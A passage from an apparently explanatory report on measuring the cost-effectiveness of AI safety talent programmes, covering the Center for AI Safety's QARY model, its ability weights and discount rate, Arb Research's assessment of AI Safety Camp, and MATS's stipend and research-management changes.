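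For Atlas, that benefit comes from a large change in what a few young people might research many years later, while for the social it comes from a small, immediate change in what established researchers do, multiplied by the high weight on professors. One reader who ran the code was surprised that an evening event could raise the average relevance of attendees' research from 0.206 to 0.257. The Center's rough attendance count included anyone who stayed for more than five minutes.

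The Center estimated the change in relevance by asking people with experience of these programmes what they thought participants worked on before and after. It agreed that this was far from ideal and said it would rather survey participants in future. Another reader replied that the method was fine for turning intuitions into decisions, but not very useful to anyone who didn't know where the intuitions came from. The Center calculated that switching between two plausible views of which topics matter could change a result a thousandfold.

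A high score is also little help in deciding where to put the next million dollars, because a funder can't spend it on 190 socials at the same conference. The Center expected a funder with a large budget to want several kinds of programme.

The model gives no value to the work of politicians or lobbyists, so a scheme such as Horizon, which places people in government, would score close to zero however well it worked.

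#### Readers' challenges to the ability weights

The two direct-funding rows show whether a programme does better than paying a researcher directly. One reader couldn't see how one year of a scientist's time could equal 84 years of research. The model multiplies a weight of 10 for this scientist's ability by a weight of 10 for working on trojans, which makes 100, and small deductions for timing and productivity reduce this to 84.

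The conclusion depends on the scientist's ability weight of 10. With a weight of 1, the scientist would produce 8.4 QARYs, or 17 per $1 million, and even the summer course would look slightly better than direct funding. Most of the students in the model have weights close to 1. Using 10 therefore means assuming that a funder can reliably pick researchers who are ten times as good as average. The Center notes that ability might reasonably vary by several orders of magnitude once publication records are available, but that nobody could be nearly so confident beforehand. MATS's experience with admission scores supports the latter point.

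Other readers asked where the weights came from. One asked how the Center had estimated differences in ability, and which inputs were based on evidence from the programmes rather than on the Center's own views. Another found that every ability setting in the published parameter files was 1, and asked where the value of 10 was stored.

A commenter defended the weights for types of researcher more fully, arguing that valuing a scientist at ten times a new PhD graduate fits how selective scientists' jobs are and probably understates the gap in citations. This is some evidence for the weights, but citations are a weak guide to how much AI safety would lose if a particular scientist did something else.

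### The discount on later research

The model treats research done a year from now as 20 per cent less valuable than research done today. After eight years, roughly when a third-year undergraduate might finish a PhD, a year of research is worth

0.8⁸ ≈ 0.17

of a year today, so one research year now equals about six then. The Center's reason was that new research fields often grow exponentially, so early work has more influence on their direction. If interpretability had started a year earlier, it suggested, the subfield might have had 20 per cent more researchers by 2023. It thought that a discount of 30 per cent was also plausible, and that expecting advanced AI soon would push the rate up.

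Others think the best safety research will need more advanced models and better concepts than exist today. Someone who values each year of research 20 per cent *more* than the year before would give up a year of research now for as little as 0.23 of a year of research eight years from now.

This disagreement can reverse the comparison between students and professionals. Suppose one programme gets professionals to do four extra years of safety research now, and another gets students to do ten extra years in eight years' time. At a discount of 20 per cent a year, the students' work is worth 1.7 years today, less than half as much as the professionals'. If research is instead worth 20 per cent more each year it is delayed, the students' work is worth 43 years. The two programmes are equal at a discount of about 11 per cent a year, so the students' programme is worth more at any lower discount,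 even if earlier research is still more valuable than later research.

The same thing happens in the Center's results. Before the model adjusted for timing, productivity and people leaving the field, undergraduate stipends were far ahead of the Trojan Detection Challenge, at 18,000 to 5,500. After those adjustments, the Challenge was slightly ahead, at 390 to 340.

A discount rate also changes which assumptions matter in the invented fellowship. Without discounting, a 40-year career is worth 13 times as much as three years of work. At 20 per cent a year, 40 years are worth about 5.0 and three years about 2.4, because the later decades hardly count. If two funders both discount heavily, they may therefore agree about the fellowship even if they disagree about when AI systems will overtake human researchers.

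At a discount rate of 20 per cent a year, a programme's value also depends on how soon its participants do useful work. In the discussion of *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, Bergal observes that many newcomers do so in under a year, which implies a loss of at most 20 per cent. A programme whose participants need eight years would lose 83 per cent.

### Arb Research's assessment of AI Safety Camp

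AI Safety Camp, a part-time online programme in which teams work on research projects, takes a much simpler approach to cost. In early 2024 it was running its ninth edition without funding, with 130 participants and 26 projects. *This might be the last AI Safety Camp* (2024) reports a preliminary result from an assessment the organisers commissioned from Arb Research, which found that the camp had produced one new AI safety researcher for every $12,000 to $30,000 of funding.

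According to one former participant, Arb mostly asked alumni what they thought of the camp and what they were doing now. This person doubted that Arb had found everyone, because a grant that grew out of their own project was missing until they pointed it out. For a second report, the organisers also asked Arb to interview their most successful alumni about how much the camp had mattered to them.

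The result doesn't subtract people who would have become researchers anyway, so it is comparable with the invented fellowship's $67,000 per placement, not its $200,000 per added person. Arb itself warned, in a passage Thomas-Walters quotes, that the camp draws on people already interested in AI safety, who "may not have needed AISC to break into AIS research in the first place". If half of the researchers counted would have entered the field without the camp, the cost per added researcher doubles to between $24,000 and $60,000. If nine in ten would have, it is $120,000 to $300,000. BlueDot's cost per newcomer likewise depends on how many people the course gets credit for.

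A cost per researcher based on funding also leaves out unpaid work. The organisers had been living on their savings, and project leaders gave their time in return for help with their research, so a camp that paid everyone would cost more per researcher.

#### Past results and the next camp

One critic argued that a few researchers produce most of the value, so the camp should measure its alumni's research instead of counting new researchers. He also found only two papers from 2022 or later on the camp's list of project publications, although the latest completed camp had 52 participants. An organiser replied that most of the benefit comes from what people learn, and that many alumni have publications that aren't on the list. She agreed that counting alumni's later research was reasonable, but said it would take much more work.

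A grantmaker who had assessed the camp for the Long-Term Future Fund, which supports work on catastrophic risks, raised a different problem. He thought well of the fund's grants to earlier camps, but judged the project leaders in the 2023 camp to be much weaker than in past years and was unexcited by almost all of their research directions. He considered paying for only the few projects he liked, then recommended against funding the camp.

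The assessment covered past camps and the grantmaker was considering a future one, so both could be right. The past cost per researcher is a good forecast only if the next cohort has similar participants, projects and leaders.

A weaker programme can still be worth running if it is cheap. The organisers needed $28,000 for a minimal version of the next camp, which would have matched Arb's figure by producing one or two new researchers. Another former participant thought the camp had less impact than MATS but guessed it was about 50 times cheaper. By the end of April 2024, the organisers had announced a tenth edition.

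### When to expand, change or stop

A cost per person is useful only if some value of it would change what the organisers do. Suppose the invented fellowship's funder will pay up to $300,000 for each person added after displacement. If the fellowship spends $2 million, it has to add at least 6.7 people. If half the jobs would have been filled equally well anyway, it has to add 13.3 people before displacement, which requires a gap of about 33 points.

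The first cohort's result is inconclusive because its interval of 4 to 46 points includes the target of 33. If nine cohorts narrowed the interval to between 18 and 32 points, the fellowship would have missed the target. Its organisers could then cut the cost to $1.5 million without reducing the effect, train people for harder-to-fill jobs, only a third of which had equally good candidates available, or end the fellowship.

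Several other results would call for a change in design:

| Result | What it suggests | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| The whole interval is above 33 points, and employers confirm that no more than half the jobs had an equally good candidate | The fellowship is worth its cost | Expand, if applicants and mentors near the threshold are good enough |
| Fellows' research improves, but they get no more jobs than near-miss applicants | Employers have few posts, or the near-miss applicants found other training | Admit fewer people, or train them for other roles |
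| Fellows get more jobs, but judges see no improvement in their research | The fellowship mainly screens candidates | Try a shorter, cheaper version |
| The gap closes by 2030 | The fellowship accelerated people and converted few | Recalculate the benefit in person-years |
| The whole interval is below 33 points after the changes | The money would do more good elsewhere | Stop |

Expansion needs its own calculation because some costs don't depend on the number of participants. Suppose $400,000 of the $2 million is fixed, leaving $40,000 per place. Ten more places would cost $400,000. If the effect near the admission threshold is 15 points, they would add 1.5 people at $267,000 each, compared with an average of $200,000 for the present cohort. Displacement would double both figures, so the expansion would cost $533,000 per added person and fail the funder's test, even if the existing places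 had passed it.

#### Revisions at MATS

MATS relied on a survey of its alumni when it cut its stipend to $4,800 a month for winter 2023–24. In that survey, 85 per cent said they would have accepted that rate. MATS heard of one person who didn't apply because of the cut. By autumn 2026 it was offering $5,000.

The invented fellowship could apply a stricter test. Cutting its stipend by $1,000 a month would save $120,000 over three months, enough for three more places at $40,000 each. If each place adds a quarter of a person, the cut gains 0.75 of a person before displacement. The organisers should reverse the cut if it loses them more than 0.75 of a person, for instance because people without savings turn down their offers. They can find out by asking everyone who declines why they did, and by checking whether fewer applicants without another income accept.

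MATS also replaced its optional coaching sessions with research management. In autumn 2023 it ran a trial in which a staff member met weekly with one mentor's scholars, asked about their research and sent the mentor a summary. The mentor was enthusiastic, and MATS offered the service widely that winter. Afterwards, scholars said on average that it was worth as much to them as a grant of $1,711, and mentors said $5,900. These valuations add up to about $184,000, which gives a rough ceiling on what the service should cost. Only 7 per cent of scholars thought their mentor would have supported them better without it.

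That was a sensible way to introduce a change, though participants may value a service that does little for their research. MATS could now test whether research management improves research by giving a random half of its groups an extra hour of it a week and having judges compare the projects.

MATS's experience with the coding test shows the risk of expanding a practice without trying it out first. In 2024, MATS planned to give the test to many more applicants to save mentors' time, and it only questioned the test's value two years later. A trial with one cohort before the expansion might have raised those doubts much sooner.

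Stopping one programme can also free resources for another. The Center for AI Safety closed its undergraduate summer course and replaced it with an introductory course that it expected to be more cost-effective. The Center can test that expectation against the old course's 19 QARYs per $1 million, provided it calculates both figures with the same weights.
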